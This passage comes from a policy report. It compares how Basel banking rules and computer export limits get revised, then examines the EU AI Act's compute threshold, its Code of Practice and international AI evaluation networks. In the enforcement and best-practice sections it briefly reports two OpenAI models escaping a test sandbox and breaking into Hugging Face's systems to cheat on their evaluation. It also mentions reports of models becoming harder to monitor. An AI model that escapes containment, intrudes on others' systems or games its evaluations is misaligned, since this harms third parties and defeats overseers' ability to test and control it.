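| Completion of Basel III | December 2014 | December 2017 | January 2023 | 36 | 61 |
| Crypto-asset standard | June 2021 | December 2022 | January 2026 | 18 | 37 |

The networks took a median of 18 months to agree on a revision, and a median of 30 months passed between agreement and application. The median time from first proposal to application was 56 months. If frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, it would increase about 1,800-fold in that time.

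That comparison is a little unfair to the Committee. Most of these revisions were long rulebooks, and the Committee deliberately gave banks time to raise capital without cutting their lending. An AI developer might need only weeks to comply with a new reporting threshold. The time taken to agree on each revision, which ranged from six to sixty months, is probably a better guide to how fast an AI network could act.

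The 1988 Accord was agreed only seven months after the Committee published its proposal, but much of the work had been done earlier. Members had worried about falling capital since the start of the decade, and American and British regulators had put pressure on the others by announcing a joint scheme in January 1987. The long deadline seems to have worked, as the Committee confirmed in September 1993 that the Group of Ten's large international banks were meeting the minimum.

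The market-risk amendment added a capital charge for losses on traded assets such as shares, bonds and currencies, and went through two consultations. Basel II took the longest to negotiate, at five years. It was meant to make capital requirements follow risk more closely, partly by letting banks use their own models, and the Committee consulted banks, supervisors and outside observers for years. Members were due to start applying it at the end of 2006, with the most advanced methods following a year later. It was out of date within two years of its start, and its weaknesses were apparent even before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008.

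The Committee then moved much faster. In January 2009 it proposed higher capital requirements for complex securitisations (bundles of loans sold on to investors) and for banks' trading, and it agreed them in July. Basel III followed. The governors who oversee the Committee settled its main numbers in September 2010, nine months after the first Basel III proposal. They raised the minimum for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a 2.5% buffer. This is the best evidence that a network can tighten a number quickly, but banks did not have to start meeting the new minimums until 2013, and some of the reforms were phased in until 2019.

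The original 8% is still the basic minimum. The Committee has mostly revised what counts as capital, how banks measure risk, and what they must hold on top of the minimum. AI thresholds tied to harm seem to follow a similar pattern. In banking, revising the measurement has been the slow part.

### Where the final Basel III rules stand

The crisis also destroyed confidence in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The Committee finished revising that calculation between 2017 and 2019, about a decade after the problem became obvious. According to Esho, the main revisions, on credit and operational risk, were in force in over 80% of member jurisdictions by late 2025.

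The European Union has applied most of the package since January 2025, but the Commission has twice postponed the market risk rules. In January 2025 British regulators delayed their own start by a year, to January 2027.

American regulators proposed their version in July 2023 and met fierce opposition. In March 2026 the three responsible agencies withdrew it and issued three new proposals, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new proposals set no date for banks to comply. More than eight years after the Committee reached agreement, the United States, which has the world's most important financial centre, had only draft rules. American banks do follow the first part of Basel III, which every Committee member has adopted.

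The United States also has most frontier AI developers. If it treated an AI network's decisions the same way, a new threshold could bind developers in Europe and leave out most of the companies it was meant for.

### The crypto-asset standard

Bank capital changes slowly compared with AI, so the Committee's handling of crypto-assets, a fast-moving technology, is a fairer test. Its standard sorts crypto-assets into two groups. Group 1 contains digital versions of ordinary assets, and stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually against a currency) that meet conditions such as having a supervised issuer. Banks mostly treat Group 1 assets like traditional assets.

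Everything else goes into Group 2, where most assets carry a risk weight of 1,250%. Multiplying 1,250% by the 8% minimum capital ratio gives 100%, so a bank must hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of exposure. The standard also caps a bank's total Group 2 exposure at 2% of its Tier 1 (higher-quality) capital.

The governors endorsed the standard in December 2022 with a start date of 1 January 2025, according to *BIS* (2022) by the law firm CMS. A year later the Committee proposed stricter conditions for stablecoins and took comments until 28 March 2024. In July the Basel Committee (2024) published the final changes and set 1 January 2026 as the start date for the amended standard. Tightening the conditions took only about seven months, but the standard started a year later than planned.

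In November 2025, six weeks before the new start date, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to "expedite" a review of parts of the standard. Trade groups had asked regulators earlier that year to pause the standard, according to Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review*. In February and again in May 2026, the Committee promised an update by the end of the year. On 3 December, it announced that the review was continuing and that the update would come in the first quarter of 2027, as FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026) reported. The Committee had not proposed any changes by then, more than a year after agreeing to expedite the review.

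Most of the questions, including how to treat assets on blockchains that anyone can join, had been on the Committee's list since 2022. Esho explained that members still disagreed about how risky stablecoins were and what they were useful for. He also conceded that no stablecoin in circulation met the conditions for the standard's stablecoin category in Group 1.

The delay has probably done little harm so far, because banks held only about €14 billion of crypto-assets at the end of 2024. But it suggests that a network does not act quickly just because the technology is changing quickly. Rapid change gives members more to disagree about, and they have to start again when the market shifts. Esho also said of the Basel rules in general that countries find it harder to fully implement standards that keep changing. Regulators who revised an AI threshold every few months could end up with several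 versions in force at once.

### Do networks loosen faster than they tighten?

On 27 March 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the governors postponed the final Basel III rules from January 2022 to January 2023 without public consultation. The Committee took six months to agree on the 2009 repairs, its fastest tightening in the table, and the deadline fell 29 months after that.

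The postponement was reasonable, since banks and supervisors had an emergency to deal with and the existing rules stayed in force. But postponing a standard is also faster than tightening one, because tightening requires every member to write a new rule. A member that has not yet written the rule can postpone it by doing nothing, so the slowest country does not delay a postponement.

Whenever a deadline in this record changed, it moved later. The Committee postponed the trading rules in the 2009 package from the end of 2010 to the end of 2011, and the crypto-asset standard and the final Basel III rules were each delayed by a year. I would not expect any network to bring deadlines forward often, because companies plan around published dates and would complain.

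There is weaker evidence that the Committee loosens the numbers themselves quickly. One of its limits works much like a compute threshold for AI. Banks above a certain size must report the data used to identify those whose failure would threaten the whole financial system. The Committee set this limit at €200 billion in 2013. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on its method for identifying these banks. Walker (2026) reports in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that the limit could rise to €350 billion, which would exempt 24 banks from reporting. A 75% increase therefore took thirteen years to reach the proposal stage, whereas frontier training compute grows by that much in about four months.

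The Committee seems to postpone rules quickly and to change their content slowly in either direction, except in a crisis. Export controls on computers have a much stronger bias toward loosening.

### Limits on exported computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 whose members could block one another's sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar is looser. Its members (33 in 2002) agree by consensus on a list of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence, even for goods that another member has just refused to sell.

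Governments measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for the US Congress, traced how the American limit rose. The figures below for 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Announced | Limit above which exports needed a licence (MTOPS) | Increase |
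| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

The limit roughly doubled every year for a decade. Some increase was plainly necessary, because by 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer could perform 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level at which the Commerce Department had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. An AI compute threshold that followed the frontier at fivefold growth a year would have to rise as much in a little over four years as this limit did in ten.

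These revisions were much faster than any in banking. The audit agency GAO noted that the August 2000 increase took effect immediately. The main delay came from a domestic law, the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998, which required the president to justify to Congress any increase in the level at which exporters had to notify the government, and then to wait six months.

The network may not deserve much credit for these revisions, because the United States often moved first and alone. It had coordinated supercomputer sales with Japan, the other main producer, under a 1984 agreement, but in 1993 it decided to raise the limit to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its limit only to 1,500. In January 2002 the United States raised its limit to 190,000 without the consent of the other Wassenaar members, whose limits stayed at 28,000. This gave American exporters an advantage, and State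 Department officials told auditors that it might make it harder to reach consensus on other controls.

### What the auditors found

Auditors at the GAO, which investigates government programmes for Congress, repeatedly criticised the reasons given for raising the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its claim that high-performance computers had become uncontrollable. In 2000 the GAO told Congress that it could not assess the 1999 increase because officials had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

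The 2002 increase fared worst. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), it began with an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be on the market in large numbers by early 2002. The Commerce Department did not do its own study of foreign availability, because industry "had made its case informally". The president's report named ten companies that would make such servers, but when the auditors contacted them, only Unisys was making them.

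The law also required the president to assess how the newly unrestricted computers could help foreign militaries, but the report contained little such analysis. A 2001 study by the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers. The new limit was nineteen times that level. Defence officials told the auditors that they had based the limit on the market and on what the government thought it could control, rather than on military uses.

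The State Department argued in its defence that buyers could link smaller machines into clusters, so limits on single computers no longer worked. A Defense Department analysis disputed that clusters were equivalent to single large machines. Even if the State Department was right, the limit no longer reflected danger, only what companies were selling. Regulators who raise an AI compute threshold to keep pace with the frontier could easily make the same mistake, because a model does not become safer when more companies can build one.

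Changing the measure took much longer than changing the number. In 1995, the Stanford study called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. By 2002, according to GAO, neither industry nor government considered it valid, but a government review of alternatives had no deadline. Wassenaar members approved a replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, in December 2005. It is the sum of each processor's peak rate of adding and multiplying large floating-point numbers, weighted by 0.9 for vector processors (which apply one instruction to many numbers at once) and 0.3 for others.

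After ten years of complaints, the United States was using the new measure within about six months of the agreement. This measure was better, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's reasons for the new limit again fell short of what the law required.

### What made some revisions quick

Crisis is the clearest cause of fast revision in banking. Regulators agreed on the 2009 repairs in six months and Basel III in twelve, while Basel II, negotiated in calmer years, took sixty. A crisis gives regulators evidence that is hard to dispute and makes it embarrassing for banks to object, but the harm comes first. AI regulators have not had an equivalent shock. When the Basel Committee (2026) discussed frontier AI in May, members acknowledged that misuse could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks on banks, and agreed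 to continue monitoring developments.

A small membership also seems to help. The Group of Ten countries agreed on the 1988 Accord in seven months, while the Committee now needs consensus among 28 jurisdictions. A useful AI network might need only a handful of members, because few countries have frontier developers. But the United States and Japan could not agree on a single number in 1993, although they were allies and together had practically the whole supercomputer market. The United States and China, the main rivals in AI, would start from a worse position.

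The quickest changes harmed almost no organised group. Nobody lobbied against a year's delay in 2020, and computer makers were asking for higher export limits. When a limit was too high, the public bore a risk that officials had not measured. AI thresholds have the same imbalance. A network could probably raise a compute threshold quickly when it started to catch harmless models, since companies would welcome the change and regulators would have less work. Lowering it, or adding a capability threshold that delayed a leading model, would impose large costs on a few powerful companies, whose governments would have to agree.

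## How the European Union revises its AI threshold and code of practice

When banking and export-control networks agreed on a number, each member still had to adopt it at home. In the European Union, the Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold for all 27 member states with a single measure, without further action by national parliaments or regulators. Yet the threshold appears to be the figure legislators chose in 2023. This suggests that ratification is not the main obstacle to keeping thresholds up to date, contrary to what Slaughter's argument implies.

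### Which models the strict rules cover

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The developer must include its compute estimate and explain how it made the estimate.

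A developer can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. It weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months later.

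This second route is the Act's protection against capable models that developers train with little compute. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed several techniques that undermine a compute threshold, including distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output. It also described the Commission as under-resourced, and someone has to find and test such models before the Commission can designate them.

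The Commission does not appear to have designated any model on capability grounds. One reason may be that the Scientific Panel started late. The Commission had planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained full enforcement powers in August 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, MLex). It invited applications in June 2025 (European Commission, 2025, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*) but appointed the 60 members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*), so there was no panel for ten of those twelve months.

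### How the Commission can change the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that amends parts of an EU law under powers granted by that law. The Commission must therefore keep the threshold up to date, but it also decides when an update is necessary.

Article 97 sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, and it normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, the Commission sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where national governments sit. Either can block the act within three months and can extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of countries'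 populations. If both say early that they will not object, the act can take effect sooner. Either can also take away the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

The three-month wait alone is more than half of the 5.2 months in which frontier training compute doubles. The EU process is still faster than the alternatives. California could need two years to correct its threshold, and the Basel Committee has taken a median of 18 months just to agree on a revision. Elected politicians can also veto a change to the EU threshold, although they cannot substitute their own number.

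The Act gives less guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it, and better hardware, which is a reason to raise it because more ordinary models then exceed the old figure. The definition of high-impact capabilities is also a reason to raise the threshold, because it refers to the most advanced models at the time, but the aim of controlling systemic risk is not.

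The Commission could avoid some of this conflict by using the same procedure to add benchmarks and other indicators. A recital of the EU AI Act recommends supplementing the compute threshold in this way.

### Three years at 10^25

By July 2025 the threshold already looked out of date. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now sits on the Scientific Panel, supported a revision and a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief national governments on an update at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September.

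In October 2025 the Commission's research service published a study of how to measure training compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed adjusting the threshold at regular reviews, with regulators and expert groups assessing it continually. In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

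The published text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 in September 2026. If the European Commission had adopted a new figure later that month, the three-month veto period would normally still have been running in early December. The Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the published summary of the Board's 18 November meeting, covers industrial AI, recent incidents and national experience with the Act, but does not mention the threshold. The Board expects to meet next in early March.

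The EU changed other parts of the Act during this period. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025 and they took effect on 27 July 2026, so Parliament and national governments completed a full legislative procedure in about eight months. Meanwhile, the Commission did not use its quicker power to change the threshold.

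The deadline probably explains the difference. Most of the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, before the technical standards companies needed were ready. If legislators had done nothing, thousands of companies would have faced rules they did not know how to follow. By contrast, when the Commission leaves the compute threshold unchanged, a few more developers file notifications.

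### How many models cross the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. It lists another 22 that it believes fall below the threshold, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it. These counts stop in mid-2025, so the current total must be higher. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

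Published counts differ partly because outsiders have to estimate the compute. Erben and colleagues describe two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, adjusting for time when the chips were not fully busy. The other uses the size of the model and its training data, counting about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) for a typical language model. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 6 × 4.05×10^11 × 1.56×10^13, or 3.8×10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

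Many developers do not publish these details. For their models, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way at 1.6×10^25 each, so either could be below the threshold. Regulators should have more accurate figures because developers must give them an estimate, but they still need a way to check it. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of both methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

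Epoch AI's list also shows which developers would gain from a higher threshold. Of the 25 models on the list with a compute figure, out of 33 in total, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are above 10^26, the threshold California uses. The only European developer on the list is France's Mistral, and tripling the EU threshold would have exempted both of its models, which are at about 1.1×10^25 and 2.1×10^25.

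On Epoch AI's figures, growth in training compute would have offset even a tenfold increase in the threshold in about a year and a half. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. That median is roughly the number Epoch had found above 10^25 in mid-2025.

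If the threshold stays the same, the workload will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Older models should need much less attention than new ones, but someone has to decide which can be ignored.

### The guidelines and the Code of Practice

The Commission has moved faster when it could avoid amending the Act. In April 2025 it circulated draft guidelines on which models count as general-purpose AI, and about three months later, in July, it published the final version. The final version raised the compute figure that helps to identify such models from 10^22 to 10^23 operations, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. But the Commission was correcting a draft before anyone had to rely on it, and the guidelines are not legally binding, according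 to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI guidelines* (2025).

The most detailed rules are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted under the AI Office's supervision. The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, and the final version appeared on 10 July. Following it is voluntary, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies to developers of models with systemic risk and covers four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation.

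The Code leaves each signatory to set its own capability thresholds for these dangers. Each signatory writes a framework that divides the risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, reassesses the framework at least once a year and gives the AI Office access to it.

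Signatories also have to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. These forecasts could help the AI Office notice sooner that a threshold no longer fits, which is the first step of a revision. If several companies told the office that they expected to reach the same tier within six months, it could start checking, before any model got there, whether the tests and safeguards for that tier were good enough.

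The forecasts will only be as good as the companies' judgement, though, and Anthropic may have taken almost four months to notice that it had crossed its automated-research threshold. Outsiders may also be unable to check the forecasts, because the Code only requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office and the AI Board to monitor regularly whether codes of practice meet their objectives. The AI Office must also encourage and facilitate their review and adaptation, particularly as formal standards emerge, but the article sets no date for a review. The internal note from February 2026 listed codes of practice as a lower priority, along with the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Because the note was about secondary legislation, the entry on codes of practice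 may refer to the formal act by which the Commission could approve the Code for the whole EU, rather than to the Code's text.

So far the AI Office seems to have developed the Code by interpreting it. On 2 February 2026 it set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help the 29 signatories apply the Code consistently, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of one commitment. It examines who inside a company should oversee, own, monitor and independently check systemic risks, and turns the answer into a checklist. Signatories can therefore learn much more precisely what the AI Office might expect without any change to the Code's text.

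The Taskforce is the system's closest equivalent to the Florence Forum for electricity, but it is narrower because its only members are the signatories and the regulator. The AI Board brings national regulators together, but at the November meeting they compared experiences with AI literacy, supervised testing schemes and banned practices. They had little to compare on frontier models because the AI Office supervises those centrally.

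Formal standards would eventually give companies more legal certainty, since only a developer that follows them can be presumed to comply with the Act. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that Parliament updates. It had requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026, whereas the Code took less than a year to write.

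### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, request access to models and test them. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offence.

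The unit responsible for using these powers had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On GovAI's forecast, it would have between three and nine models per staff member by the end of 2028 if it did not grow. By October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

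The first cases arose from accidents. In July two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. Its members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk adds.

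Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that it is uncertain whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A model that escapes during testing might therefore fall outside the rules, however much compute its training took. A better threshold would not fix this, because it matters only for models the Act covers.

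The panel is still getting started. At its 23 November meeting in Brussels, members were deciding what to work on first, in areas including evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. Most members are academics, and no country may have more than three nationals on the panel, according to the European Commission. That should make it harder for one government or company to dominate it. Members also sign a declaration of confidentiality, so outsiders will depend on what the Commission chooses to publish about their advice.

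Verification is another weak point. In November, a group of campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check these, including claims about compute and test results. With about three dozen staff, the AI Office will probably have to accept most of developers' claims for now.

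### Which parts have moved

On paper, the EU has most of the cycle that Sabel and Zeitlin describe. Legislators set a broad goal, controlling systemic risk, and a provisional measure for identifying the models that pose it. Companies choose how to pursue the goal, and they report to the AI Office. The Act provides for revising both the measure and the Code.

Two parts of the cycle look different in practice. Companies are experimenting with different approaches, whereas Sabel and Zeitlin had national regulators in mind. The companies also report to a central supervisor and do not review one another, as European electricity regulators did with their auctions. This may be sensible, since competitors could not safely see each other's test results. But it means that only the AI Office can compare all the frameworks, and it has had little time or staff to do so.

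The parts have also moved at very different speeds:

| Part of the system | Who can change it | Who outside can block a change | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | Commission | Parliament or Council, within three to six months | Apparently still 10^25 |
| Designation of individual models | Commission | EU courts, after the decision | No known designation on capability grounds |
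| Commission guidelines | Commission | Nobody beforehand | One figure raised tenfold between draft and final version |
| Code of Practice | AI Office, with drafters and signatories | Nobody beforehand, though companies can decline to sign | Interpreted further, with no known revision |
| Companies' own risk tiers | Each company | Nobody beforehand, though the AI Office can challenge them | Anthropic's policy revised five times between February and July |

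The veto does not explain why the threshold stayed the same, because the Commission never sent Parliament or the Council a change to veto. A more likely cause is disagreement over whether to raise or lower it. France and Germany wanted to raise it to help local companies. After the summer's incidents, a proposal that exempted dozens of models would have been hard to defend, and lowering the threshold would have added work for an office already short of staff.

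The lack of a penalty default for the threshold probably mattered too. The Code had one, because the Commission could have imposed common rules on all developers if nobody had finished an adequate code by 2 August 2025. The drafters published the Code about three weeks before that date. Nothing similar forces a decision on the threshold, and a review listed as a priority can slip from one year to the next.

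The delay has probably done little direct harm so far. The models behind the summer's incidents were almost certainly well above 10^25, so the delay has mostly meant extra paperwork for developers and taken attention the AI Office could have given to more dangerous models. Missing a capable model trained with less compute would be a more serious failure, and nobody seems to have tested the designation power meant to catch such models.

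The risk tiers matter more than the compute threshold in deciding what happens to a dangerous model, but outsiders have the least influence over them. Parliament could stop the Commission from raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, even if the change affected only a few models of little concern, but it has no vote when a company redefines the level of hacking ability at which it must add safeguards. The AI Office can object, but only if it notices that the new definition is weaker and has the expertise to argue the point with the company.

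## What regulator networks have agreed on frontier AI since 2024

The EU has a numerical threshold that it could revise. Governments have not yet agreed on an international one, although ministers committed in 2024 to start work on it. The bodies that might do that work for them have mostly shared information and written advice.

### The Seoul commitment

On 22 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement promising to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never agreed to do this before. The thresholds would mark when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, for example by helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. They are closer to capability thresholds than risk thresholds,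 since their description includes no probability of harm.

The statement was vague about the next steps. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that it "lacked specificity", although it listed factors that might count, such as a model's safeguards, foreseeable misuse and reach. The UK government said the ambition was to write proposals with companies, civil society and academics for discussion before France hosted the next summit. There was no date for an agreement.

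The day before, 16 companies had signed separate commitments to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's digital secretary, described a division of labour in which companies would decide when not to release a model and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The companies have gone much further than the countries, and GovAI counts twelve with safety frameworks. The companies' task was easier because each could act alone and a few had started before Seoul.

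The Paris summit of February 2025 did not produce shared thresholds. Its final declaration was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. Experts at the summit discussed risk thresholds, but the OECD's account of their meeting mostly explains why they are hard to write. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). As of early December 2026, more than thirty months after the Seoul summit, governments do not appear to have agreed on any red lines.

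The Seoul ministers' failure to publish a common threshold counts against the view that treaties and ratification are what slow governments down, because they needed neither to do it. The change of American administration in January 2025 probably set the work back, but the proposals were due only weeks later.

### A network for measuring AI

In November 2024, government bodies from nine countries and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten members had signed the Seoul ministerial statement six months earlier.

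The institutes had a narrower task than the ministers, and thresholds were a matter for governments. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed that it was important to work together "to advance the science of AI safety". The ministers expected the institutes to share good practice and test data and to make their testing guidelines compatible.

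Most of the institutes could not have imposed a threshold at home either. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it can fine developers. In Slaughter's terms, the institutes form an information network with some ambition to harmonise methods. They only partly fit the idea of regulators who agree on common rules and then enforce them.

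In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits "safety", a word the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names that year.

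According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government's CAISI takes part because it wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it will keep advocating for US interests. Basel Committee members promise to look beyond national interests, but Verdier would say that they defend their own banks anyway, so the difference may be mostly one of tone. Still, an official with CAISI's instructions would struggle to justify a common limit that fell mainly on American companies.

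In February 2026 the network published its first list of agreed points, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed that evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, give estimates of uncertainty, and consider how models behave in different languages. These points are sensible and uncontroversial.

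Members left open whether evaluations should use risk models, meaning theories of how the thing measured could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that not every test is about danger. But a threshold tied to harm needs this kind of theory, and members who have not settled when to use one are a long way from agreeing how much harm is too much. They had not even agreed on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

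### The first best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. *Best Practice* explains to third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models, how to define the capability to measure, choose among existing tests, design the procedure, get the model to perform at the right level, and run and debug the test.

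Parts of this advice would probably help regulators who share a threshold get more similar results for the same model. Evaluators should grade every model's answers by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts if they want to know the most a model can do, since a badly suited prompt can make a capable model look weak. They should check whether a test is "saturated", meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them, much as METR's tasks became too easy for Mythos Preview. If a model does the grading, people should check a sample of its marks.

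The document covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, and only tests that others have already built. It leaves out most of the tests that existing thresholds rely on.

| Kind of test left out | A threshold or duty that depends on it |
| --- | --- |
| Agents using tools on long tasks | OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research |
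| Whether a model matches human specialists | Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| Whether a model makes people more capable than they would be without it | The Seoul ministers' example of help with chemical or biological weapons |
| How a model tends to behave | Risk tiers for loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice |
| Deliberate attempts to break safeguards (red-teaming) | OpenAI's rule that safeguards must be good enough before it deploys a model at High |

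The network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first and because other organisations had already published guidance on agents, including on how to configure the sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent is tested. In the same month, though, two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

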